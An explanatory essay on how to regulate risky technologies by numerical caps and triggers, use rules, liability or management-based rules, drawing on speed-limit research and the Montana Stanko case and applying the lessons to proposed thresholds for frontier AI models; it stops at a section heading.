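# Regulating technologies by one measurable quantity or by outcomes, and what this means for AI

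## What is the difference between regulating a quantity, a use and an outcome?

Some laws on dangerous technologies set a numerical limit in advance, such as how fast a car may go on a given road or how much sulphur dioxide a power station may emit. Some restrict what people may use a technology for. Others let people choose their methods but hold them responsible for the damage they cause. Many industries are subject to a mixture of these laws.

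The choice between these forms became a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2026, when leading developers began to debate a numerical limit on their own models. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed basing shared safety standards on a score of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far "superintelligence", AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. They did not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Numerical limits on cars, radiation and smoke are much older, and their record gives some idea of what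 a limit on AI could achieve and how it might fail.

### The chain from input to harm

A technology does harm at the end of a chain of events. Someone gathers inputs, such as materials, machinery and energy, and turns them into a thing with certain properties, such as power, toxicity or skill at some task. Somebody then uses it, and the use may hurt someone. For a nightclub below a block of flats, the inputs are amplifiers and loudspeakers, the property that matters is how loud they play, the use is playing dance music at one in the morning, and the harm is that the people upstairs cannot sleep. For an AI model, the inputs are data and computing power, and the property is what the model can do. One person might use it to write a bank's software and another to break into that software, in which case the harm is what the bank and its customers lose.

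A rule can apply at any link in the chain from the club's amplifiers to a neighbour's lost sleep. The town could limit the amplifiers' wattage, the loudness of the music or the hours of playing, or it could wait until a neighbour proves they have lost sleep. A rule on an early link lets officials act before anyone suffers, but they need to know how that link leads to the harm. If the club's walls are thick, for example, wattage is a poor guide to how much sleep neighbours lose.

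The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study of safety rules for hazardous industries, describes this distance as the difference between "micro" rules, which target one contributor to a problem, and "macro" rules, which target the problem itself. American vehicle safety rules are mostly micro. Regulators have divided the problem of crashes into parts and written hundreds of standards for lights, brakes, stability and occupant protection. The agency that writes them also regulates fuel economy, but there it sets an average for each manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide whether to reach it with lighter bodies, smaller engines or better aerodynamics. A numerical standard can therefore be close to the final goal or far from it. The distance affects how much the regulator must know about causes, how many rules it needs and how easily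 it can check compliance.

### Caps, triggers, uses and outcomes

A scalar threshold is a rule that depends on whether one measured number is above or below a set value. The number is usually a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Some thresholds are caps, which nobody may cross, and others are triggers, which impose duties such as testing or reporting on anyone who crosses them.

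US chemical safety law uses quantity as a trigger for extra duties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Congress later told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, to list toxic, flammable, reactive and explosive chemicals and to write safety duties for firms that use more than a specified amount of them (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*). A plant may hold as much of a listed chemical as it wants, but above the specified amount it must meet these duties. The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. It does not forbid a general-purpose model for being large, but a model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider takes on stricter duties.

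A badly placed cap forbids something harmless or lets through something dangerous. A trigger set too low mostly creates unnecessary paperwork, so a trigger can use a cruder number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give roughly this advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They would use computing power only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. OpenAI has stronger limits in mind, caps at which a developer would have to stop until it could show adequate safeguards.

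A use-based rule governs what people do with a technology, whatever its technical properties. An outcome-based rule holds people responsible for harm, or requires them to achieve a result, and lets them choose how. US employers, for example, must keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards", and the Oil Pollution Act makes offshore operators pay for spills. Neither provision lists precautions, but both can lead people to take them before any harm occurs. The National Academies give the example of the small sign that maintenance staff put out on a wet floor. The prospect of liability can lead them to do this even if no rule requires it.

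For the nightclub, the town could write any of the following.

| The town's rule | Kind of rule | What an official or a court must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Music may not exceed 45 decibels at the nearest bedroom window | Cap | A meter reading |
| Above 45 decibels, the club must log its sound levels and report them every month | Trigger | A meter reading, and whether the club sent its reports |
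| No music after midnight | Use-based | That music was playing, and the time |
| The club must compensate neighbours for a nuisance | Outcome-based | That a neighbour suffered, how badly, and that the club was the cause |

These rules apply to different cases. The cap forbids a 50-decibel party even when everyone upstairs is on holiday, but allows a 44-decibel bass line that keeps a light sleeper awake. The midnight rule forbids even quiet piano music at half past twelve. It also uses a number, but that number measures the time rather than the loudness of the music. Liability for nuisance tracks actual harm to neighbours most closely, but it applies only after they have lost sleep, and only if one of them takes the trouble to bring a claim.

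### Why an emission limit has two names

In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese calls an emissions limit "a paradigmatic example of a performance standard". *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the firm to decide how to reach it. To meet an emissions limit, a power station might fit a filter, buy cleaner coal or generate less electricity, whereas a design standard would prescribe the equipment. The label can confuse a newcomer because it makes an emissions limit look like a rule about outcomes, when the limit is also a scalar threshold, specifically a cap, since a firm breaches it by exceeding a single number.

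Both descriptions are correct, because "performance standard" concerns the firm's freedom to choose its methods, while "scalar threshold" concerns how officials decide whether the firm has complied. In an example from Coglianese and Nash, a regulator might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it might require the plants to stay at least three feet from the track. Both rules are performance standards, since the railway may cut the plants, spray them or use goats, but only the three-foot rule is a scalar threshold. An inspector can enforce that rule with a tape measure, but a railway could comply with it and still leave a wall of dry brush four feet from the track, where it could catch fire or block the view.

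An emission limit also applies before the final harm occurs. It restricts the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney, while any illness comes later and somewhere else. At the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise, one participant coined the term "trans-performance standards" for rules that aim at an ultimate goal, such as clean water, rather than a narrower one, such as the content of a factory's waste pipe. An emission limit therefore belongs with rules about quantities rather than rules about outcomes.

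The label "performance-based" is even more confusing because some professionals, the National Academies note, also use it for rules that require a firm to run a safety programme but set no level of safety.

### Rules about how a firm manages itself

A rule of that sort is more clearly called management-based. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and point out that a regulator can intervene at any stage. A technology standard governs the acting stage, a performance standard governs the output, and a management-based rule governs the planning. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and often to document that it followed the plan.

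Food safety is an example. US meat inspectors examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poorly suited to finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry firms to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm lists what could go wrong at every stage after food enters its plant. It identifies the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard, chooses its own threshold for each point, and writes down how it will check the threshold and respond to a breach. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

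Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules make most sense when officials cannot cheaply measure the output and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one prescribed method to suit them all. If the output is easy to measure, a performance standard will generally work at lower cost. The weakness of a management-based rule is that firms may not carry out their plans. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the law does not require the firm to carry it out. Under a management-based rule, our nightclub would write down who turns the bass down, when the doors close and how staff respond to complaints. The town would then have to judge whether the plan was any good and whether the club followed it.

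In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue for regulating the firm. They think the law on the most advanced AI should cover the large companies that develop it, rather than particular models or their uses.

### Three tests for a number

Whether a scalar threshold works depends heavily on the choice of number. Officials must be able to measure the number reliably and at a bearable cost. It must be hard to game, meaning hard to change without a matching change in risk. It must also be closely tied to risk, so that the danger falls when the number does.

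A quantity can pass one of these tests and fail another. The club's sound level is easy to measure, but it is easier to game than it looks, because noise meters usually give less weight to low notes, which pass easily through walls. The club can meet the limit by turning down the treble and still keep the neighbours awake with the bass. The wattage of the amplifiers is easy to read off the equipment and fairly hard to disguise, but it is only loosely related to how much sleep anyone loses. Hours of lost sleep are the harm itself, but measuring them would require monitoring the neighbours' sleep.

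A measured number can stop reflecting the risk even when nobody cheats. US regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines and hazardous household products, and manufacturers complied. Adults also struggled to open the containers, and many left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The essay in The Regulatory Review describes a similar problem with air bags. The original test used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it created extra danger for children and smaller adults. Regulators had to rewrite both standards.

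Quantities that are easy to measure are often several steps removed from the harm. In AI, Koessler and colleagues find that developers can easily measure and forecast computing power, but that it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. They find that a model's abilities are a better proxy but harder to assess. Direct estimates of risk come closest to what regulators care about, but for AI they are still highly unreliable.

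Some industries set limits on risk itself. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years in the air to accumulate a billion hours, so manufacturers have to calculate this probability rather than observe it. AI developers have nothing comparable to the long records of part failures that aircraft engineers use for such calculations.

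### How developers make a language model

The quantities proposed for AI come from different stages of building a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text from what came before. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the right answer a little more likely next time. Pachocki describes this as training a compressor, which is equivalent, because predictable text takes less space to store. The model's average error on text held back from training is its pretraining loss, and lower is better. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers set the model tasks and reward successful answers or actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki from the rival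 developer Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. "Compute", or training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators count only the pretraining run, so that they don't have to recalculate after every later adjustment. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although more computing power for pretraining still helps. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement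 learning.

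## When is a number set in advance better than a judgement made afterwards?

A legislature that wants safer driving can forbid driving faster than 55 miles per hour. Or it can forbid driving at an "excessive" speed, as Montana in effect did in the 1990s, and leave the courts to decide what was excessive. Lawyers call the 55-mile limit a rule and the ban on excessive speed a standard. In this sense an emissions limit is a rule, even though it is also called a performance standard.

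The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when their content is decided. Officials decide what a rule forbids before people act, while a court decides what a standard forbids afterwards. If courts would always find speeds above 55 mph excessive, then a 55 mph limit and a ban on excessive speed forbid the same driving, and they differ only in when someone works out which speeds are excessive.

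Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed the law should be, although rules have a reputation for being crude and standards for being subtle. A rule can be very detailed, with lower speed limits for lorries, rain and darkness, while a court can apply a standard crudely by asking only whether the driver was going faster than everyone else. People who complain that a speed limit catches safe drivers are therefore often objecting to a simple rule, and a more detailed rule might meet their objection.

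### The cost of writing a law and the cost of using it

A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because officials must investigate before they choose the number. But it usually takes less work to use. People who want to obey a standard have to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to investigate each case from the beginning.

Suppose the town with the nightclub needs a $30,000 study to choose a sensible decibel limit, after which each dispute costs $500 to settle with a meter. A ban on "unreasonable noise" needs no study, but each dispute takes a $2,500 hearing. The limit saves $2,000 per dispute, so the town recovers the cost of the study after 15 disputes. A city with 200 clubs will reach that number quickly, but a village with one club and one complaint in ten years would be wasting its money on the study.

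That sum leaves out the clubs that never end up in a dispute. They must also decide how loud to play, and under the vaguer law each needs a lawyer to guess what counts as unreasonable. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Rules therefore work best when many people often do similar things. If every case is different, one study cannot cover them all, and it makes more sense to investigate only the cases that lead to disputes.

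### Shavell's four factors

Kaplow asks when the law gets its content, which is separate from whether anyone enforces it before harm occurs. An inspector can apply a vague duty to keep a workplace safe before anyone is hurt, and a court can use a 55-mph speed limit to decide who should pay for a crash.

The economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation, which constrains people whether or not they do any harm, with liability, which makes them pay once they have done it. Under ideal conditions, liability leads firms to take the right amount of care. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The right amount minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm must always pay for the harm it causes, so it bears this whole sum and chooses the right amount of care without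 instruction from officials (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). Under negligence, the more common rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. This also leads to the right amount of care, provided the court can work out what that amount is and what the firm did.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identified four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation in practice: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

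Liability often has the advantage over regulation because the people who create a risk usually know more about it than the regulator does. The owner of a tree, for example, has a better idea than any official of how likely it is to fall on a neighbour's garage. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set the same requirement for all of them. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm depending on the firm, and the regulator knows this range but not where each firm falls within it. The best uniform requirement is to spend $86.12 on care. Ideally the least dangerous firm would spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92, so the requirement is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. However, the regulator sometimes knows more than the firms, especially where judging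 a risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

The case for regulating in advance is stronger when a firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the firm running it has $100 million in assets. A $5 million precaution would remove the risk. It would prevent an expected $10 million of harm (1% of $1 billion), so the firm should take it. But the firm can't lose more than its $100 million in assets, so the precaution would save it an expected $1 million, and it won't spend $5 million on that.

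Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The firm in the example would need $500 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring the precaution, because the firm must then spend the $5 million however little it would have to pay after an accident. Compulsory insurance could also work if insurers can check whether the firm has taken the precaution. Full cover at a fair price would cost $10 million without the precaution and nothing with it. The firm would not buy that cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of it would protect other people.

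Victims sometimes never sue. A person with lung cancer may not know whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or bad luck, and the illness may appear decades after the exposure. Harm may also be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing. Shavell's model multiplies the firm's expected payment by the probability of a suit. If that probability is one half, the firm in the example needs the full $1 billion in assets before it will take the precaution. Courts could in principle compensate by doubling the damages whenever a suit succeeds, but this gives no extra incentive to a firm that could not pay the original sum.

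Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because nobody has to go to court until something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must visit safe and dangerous firms alike. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine a firm's behaviour in more detail than inspectors can, because they examine so few firms. Individual cases are expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates in the 2008 survey that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

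Shavell thought the law's division of cases between liability and regulation was broadly sensible. Liability mostly covers falling trees and collisions between pedestrians, where the culprit is obvious and can usually pay, while officials regulate explosives, milk and carcinogens. He conceded that interest groups also influence these choices, so the law fits his reasoning only approximately.

### Using both

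Many risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, and victims can generally sue a firm even if it met every regulatory requirement. This overlap is useful in Shavell's model because, if liability already makes the more dangerous firms careful, the regulator can relax the uniform requirement and stop overburdening the safer ones.

How far the requirement can be relaxed depends on how well liability works. If each firm in the example has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, the best requirement falls from $86.12 to $70. The $70 requirement affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of liability makes the others spend more than that. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of a suit, the best requirement is $76. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance, it is $86.12 again, and liability adds nothing.

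The regulator may also know something about the hazard that the firms do not. In a second version of the example, Shavell supposes that only the regulator can see one component of the harm. If that component is larger than firms expect, the best requirement rises from $70 to $81. If it is smaller, the best requirement is zero, because the firms are already more careful than necessary.

One argument against combining regulation with liability is that courts and regulators both make mistakes, and a firm that fears being wrongly held liable may abandon a useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that it can then be efficient to protect firms that comply with regulation from lawsuits, if the activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm that too little precaution might cause. This protection makes it much more important that the regulator choose the number well, because it removes the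 threat of lawsuits that would otherwise give a firm reason to be careful even after meeting a badly chosen number.

### A threshold as a screening test

A regulator who decides to set a number still has to choose where to put it. Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan illustrate it with glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Readings between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cut-off in that range will misclassify some eyes. A lower cut-off detects more diseased eyes but also wrongly flags more healthy ones.

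Their breast cancer example shows how steep the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms can be. If doctors follow up whenever the estimated chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a 2% threshold, they might find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women.

Thresholds on a single number work in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are dangerous. Officials cannot see the danger directly, but they can measure a score that tends to be higher in dangerous firms. Safe firms average 50. Dangerous firms average 70 if the score is strongly linked to danger and 60 if the link is weak. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Catching a safe firm does society one unit of harm, while missing a dangerous one does either 5 or 20.

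| Link between score and danger | Cut-off | Dangerous firms caught | Dangerous firms missed | Safe firms wrongly caught | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 65 | 69 | 31 | 60 | **215** | 680 |
| Strong | 55 | 93 | 7 | 278 | 313 | **418** |
| Strong | 45 | 99 | 1 | 622 | 627 | 642 |
| Weak | 65 | 31 | 69 | 60 | **405** | 1,440 |
| Weak | 55 | 69 | 31 | 278 | 433 | 898 |
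| Weak | 45 | 93 | 7 | 622 | 657 | **762** |

The cut-off with the lowest total loss in each group is in bold. When a miss counts as 5 units of loss, 65 is the best of the three cut-offs for both links. When a miss counts as 20, the best cut-off falls to 55 with the strong link and 45 with the weak one. The weak score separates safe firms from dangerous ones so poorly that officials have to catch 622 safe firms to find 93 dangerous ones, compared with 278 using the strong score.

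When the score is only weakly linked to danger, it helps little. Regulating all 1,000 firms without measuring anything would produce a loss of 900 units, because 900 of them are safe. The weak score reduces this loss only to 762, while the strong score reduces it to 418. If the score had no connection with danger, the regulator would do best to ignore it and regulate either every firm or none.

A safe firm caught by mistake loses less under a trigger than under a cap, so regulators can justify setting a low trigger and a much higher cap on the same measurement. Swets and colleagues make the equivalent point about medicine, where doctors can use two or three cut-offs, each leading to a different action.

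A regulator also doesn't need to think that a firm is probably dangerous before stepping in. In a medical example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns losses of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected one and 5 to treating a healthy person. With those values, treatment is worthwhile once the chance of disease passes about 6%.

The best cut-off also depends on how common the danger is. If only 10 of the 1,000 firms were dangerous, then with the strong link the best of the three cut-offs would be 65, even with a miss weighted at 20, because almost every firm caught by a lower cut-off would be safe. A danger ten times rarer justifies the same cut-off only if each miss is weighted ten times as heavily.

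The comparison with medicine has a limit. Patients don't usually try to manipulate their eye-pressure readings, but firms can game a score once officials have set the cut-off, and the score then becomes a less reliable guide to outcomes.

### Rare and irreversible harms

These arguments are hardest to apply to rare, irreversible disasters. Kaplow's reasoning about frequency depends on how often the conduct occurs, not how often it leads to a court case. A drilling company may make the same decision about cement at every well even if blowouts are extremely rare, so the small number of cases does not by itself favour a standard. Courts make a standard clearer as they decide cases, but if the harm is irreversible, the first case comes too late for the people the standard was supposed to protect.

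Liability works poorly when the damage from a disaster exceeds the assets of whoever caused it, and compensation cannot help the dead. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, therefore emphasize preventing such losses, and value the prevention of one expected death at around $9 million.

But regulators also have trouble judging these risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that catastrophes are rare and that the worst are far worse than the typical ones, so past experience is a poor guide to their probability or size. In the earlier example, the $5 million precaution is a bargain if the chance of disaster is 1% and a waste of money if it is 0.1%. A hundred similar projects will all finish safely about 37% of the time if the chance is 1%, and about 90% of the time if it is 0.1%, so a regulator who has watched a hundred projects go well still cannot be confident which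 figure is right. The regulator has even less basis for drawing the bell curve of dangerous firms, because it may never have seen such a firm.

Experience also gives governments a reason to act. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies can learn to act together after repeated problems, but that they misperceive and neglect rare catastrophes.

*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that liability is the better tool for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. This argument is persuasive for modest harms. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $50 million accident amounts to only $5,000 of expected harm, which may be less than an inspection costs, and many firms could pay for the accident if it happened. The argument is much less persuasive for the billion-dollar disaster, where the expected harm is $10 million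 and the firm could pay only a tenth of the damages.

In Shavell's model, regulation alone is best when firms can pay for only a small part of the harm they might do. The regulator's number therefore matters most in the cases where there is the least experience for setting it.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser would rather reform liability. For disasters that one party inflicts on others, such as deepwater oil spills, they propose naming a single responsible party and making it strictly liable for all the damage. That party would have to hold substantial minimum assets and pay a tax on the expected losses beyond its ability to pay. Suppose the firm in the example had to hold $500 million. Liability would then make the precaution worth $5 million to the firm. A tax of 1% of the remaining $500 million would come to another $5 million. If the government waived the tax for firms that took the precaution,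 the precaution would be worth $10 million to the firm, the same as its value to society.

The firm could then choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when it knows more about drilling than the government does. But somebody still has to estimate the 1% chance before any disaster occurs. An official who thought the chance was 0.1% would charge a tenth of the right tax. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes charging AI developers for uninsurable risks when their systems cause smaller, related harms. A court might infer from a small accident that a larger one had been possible, but, like the official, it would still have to estimate how likely the larger one was.

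## Why do speed limits work when speed is only a stand-in for harm?

Officials who set speed limits can learn from thousands of past crashes, whereas rare disasters provide few cases to learn from. They also know fairly well how speed leads to injury. Speed is still a proxy, because fast driving hurts people only when there is a crash, and most fast journeys end safely.

A driver who sees an obstacle keeps moving at full speed until they react. If that takes one second, the car covers 25 metres at 90 km/h and 28 metres at 100 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (Nilsson, 2004) gives the example of a car that needs 100 metres to brake from 100 km/h but only 81 metres from 90 km/h. If a fallen tree lies 106 metres ahead, the driver doing 90 stops just short of it, but the driver doing 100 needs another 22 metres to stop and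 hits the tree at about 47 km/h.

The energy of a moving car also grows with the square of its speed, and the human body can absorb only a limited amount. According to *Speed and speeding* (Van den Berghe, van Schagen and colleagues, 2025), the risk of serious injury becomes critical at an impact speed of about 20 km/h for a pedestrian and 55 km/h for car occupants in a rear-end collision. Estimates of how many people die at a given speed vary widely. The paper cites one estimate that 20% of pedestrians survive an impact at 50 km/h and another that 62% survive at 70 km/h.

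### The power model

Nilsson, who worked on Sweden's speed-limit experiments from 1967 onwards, turned this reasoning into a formula. The number of injury crashes changes with the square of mean speed, as kinetic energy does. The probability that an injury crash kills someone also changes with the square. Multiplying the two gives the fourth power:

fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new mean speed ÷ old mean speed)<sup>4</sup>

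Suppose a road network has 1,000 injury crashes a year, of which 20 are fatal, and mean speed rises from 100 to 105 km/h. Injury crashes rise by a factor of 1.05<sup>2</sup>, to about 1,103. The fatal share rises by the same factor, from 2% to 2.2%. The network now has about 24.3 fatal crashes a year, 22% more than before.

The Swedish experiments roughly supported the model. Where officials raised the limit from 90 to 110 km/h, injury crashes rose by 30% and fatal crashes by 50%. On comparison roads that stayed at 90, injury crashes rose by 3% and fatal crashes fell by 6%. But researchers took few speed measurements before and after the changes, so they could not test the exponent precisely.

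The exponent has to be estimated from crash data, because physics alone does not determine how often drivers make mistakes. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) drew on 115 studies containing 526 estimates. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) gives exponents for fatal crashes of 4.1 on rural roads and motorways and 2.6 on urban roads, although the urban figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 4.9. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only data from around 2000 onwards and found higher exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. With an exponent of 5.5, a 5% rise in mean speed would mean 31% more deaths.

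Researchers are much surer that slower traffic has fewer crashes than they are of how many fewer. The formula predicts the same percentage fall in fatal crashes when traffic slows from 20 to 15 km/h as when it slows from 100 to 75, although crashes at 20 km/h rarely kill anyone. Elvik prefers an exponential model, in which each extra kilometre per hour multiplies the number of crashes by the same factor. With the 2019 estimate for deaths, an extra 5 km/h means 49% more deaths, whatever the starting speed. Both models fit the pooled data very well. On slower roads, however, Ambros and Kieć (2025), in *Are the speed-crash models applicable for low speeds?*, found that the exponential model's predictions had a statistically significant relationship with real changes in crashes in only about half of the categories they examined.

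### Places that changed their limits

A limit affects safety only if it changes how fast people drive, and many drivers exceed it. Van den Berghe and colleagues report that in observations from 20 European countries, between 24% and 77% of car drivers exceeded the limit on urban roads. The table shows six of the changes that Elvik and colleagues analysed. Its predictions come from applying their exponent of 3.9 to the measured change in mean speed.

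| Change of limit (km/h) | Mean speed before and after (km/h) | Predicted change in injury crashes | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 80 to 70 | 75.3 to 71.2 | −20% | −18% |
| South Australia, 60 to 50 | 55.8 to 52.0 | −24% | −23% |
| Canada, 50 to 40 | 50.5 to 47.2 | −23% | −50% |
| Denmark, 110 to 130 | 118.1 to 121.4 | +11% | +20% |
| Turkey, 100 to 110 | 102.0 to 105.3 | +13% | +36% |
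| United States, 83 to 67 | 93.2 to 87.1 | −23% | +45% |

In Norway, South Australia and Canada, lowering the limit by 10 km/h slowed traffic by only 3 or 4 km/h, yet injury crashes fell substantially. In the United States they rose, but that result comes from less than 5 km of road, so it may be chance. Drivers there still averaged 20 km/h over the new limit, and if some obeyed it while others did not, the wider spread of speeds could also have caused crashes.

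In September 2023 the Welsh government lowered the default speed limit on built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph, which raised the share of roads with a 20 mph limit from 2% to 37%. Waters (2024), the deputy minister responsible, reported that mean speeds on a sample of main roads fell by 4 mph within three months. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compares crashes before and after the change on 20 and 30 mph roads combined, because the roads that changed category would distort separate comparisons. By the end of 2024, collisions on these roads had fallen by 22.5%. They fell by 4.7% in England and rose by 1.5% in Scotland, neither of which had adopted the 20 mph default. Collisions on other Welsh roads hardly changed.

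That pattern is hard to explain by safer cars or a general change in traffic, which would have affected the other roads and countries too. The fall has since grown, with collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in April to June 2026 37% below the same months of 2023, according to the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*. *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* (Peters, 2026) reports that statisticians have queried the injury records of one Welsh police force, so the exact size of the fall remains uncertain. The final official evaluation is due in 2029.

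A new speed limit achieves little if drivers don't slow down. Belfast also introduced 20 mph limits, but *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* found that mean speed had changed by less than 1 mph after three years, and that the trend in collisions did not differ significantly from that at comparison sites.

Most recent changes to speed limits in the United States have been increases. *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes Charles Farmer's analysis of deaths per mile in every state from 1993 to 2017, which allowed for unemployment and other influences. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8% higher death rate on its interstates and freeways. IIHS also found that drivers became more than twice as likely to exceed 80 mph when Utah raised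 the limit on parts of an interstate from 75 to 80. That counts against the argument, often made by supporters of higher limits, that they merely legalise what drivers already do.

### Montana's experiment with a standard

Montana replaced a numerical speed limit with a standard in 1995 and later reversed the change. The state had relied on a general duty to drive at a sensible speed from 1955 until the national 55 mph limit arrived in 1974, and it returned to that duty after the national limit ended (KMPT, *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*). Under what people called the "reasonable and prudent" rule, a car driver could go as fast by day as was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead.

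On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new sports car for eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional bumps from frost. The patrolman gave Stanko a ticket for speed alone. Stanko, who drove about 50,000 miles a year and claimed never to have had an accident, appealed his conviction.

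The Montana Supreme Court ruled four to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) that this part of the law was too vague to be constitutional. The patrolman had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general could not name one either, and said it depended on the conditions and ultimately on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, each applying their own judgement. The majority also thought that finding a safe speed meant calculating sight and stopping distances, which is a job for highway engineers. Kaplow had pointed out that a standard leaves people guessing what a court will decide, and here the majority held that this kind of uncertainty made the law unconstitutional.

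In dissent, Chief Justice Turnage observed that Montanans had apparently understood the same words for 43 years. Justice Regnier, also dissenting, thought 85 mph was plainly unreasonable on that road because the patrolman had testified that Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year.

Crash data from 1995 to 1999 can show whether Montana's roads became more dangerous, but they cannot easily show whether the lack of a numerical speed limit was the cause. When the state removed its numerical limit, it also allowed faster driving, and a limit of 80 mph might have led to just as many deaths. Comparing day with night on the same roads would help rule out causes such as the weather, but it would not separate the effects of those two changes.

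Chance also makes comparisons harder in a state with few people. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical random error is the square root of the expected number. If a state expects 200 fatal crashes a year, two three-year totals can easily differ by 10% by chance. Under the power model, a 2% rise in mean speed would increase fatal crashes by only 8%, so comparing the two totals could miss the effect.

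Sweden's experiments suggest that how much a speed limit helps depends heavily on how high officials set it. Nilsson reports that fatal crashes fell by 30% when roads without a limit received one of 90 km/h, but rose by 10% when such roads received a limit of 110 km/h. Nilsson gives no comparison roads for either figure.

### From proving drunkenness to measuring it

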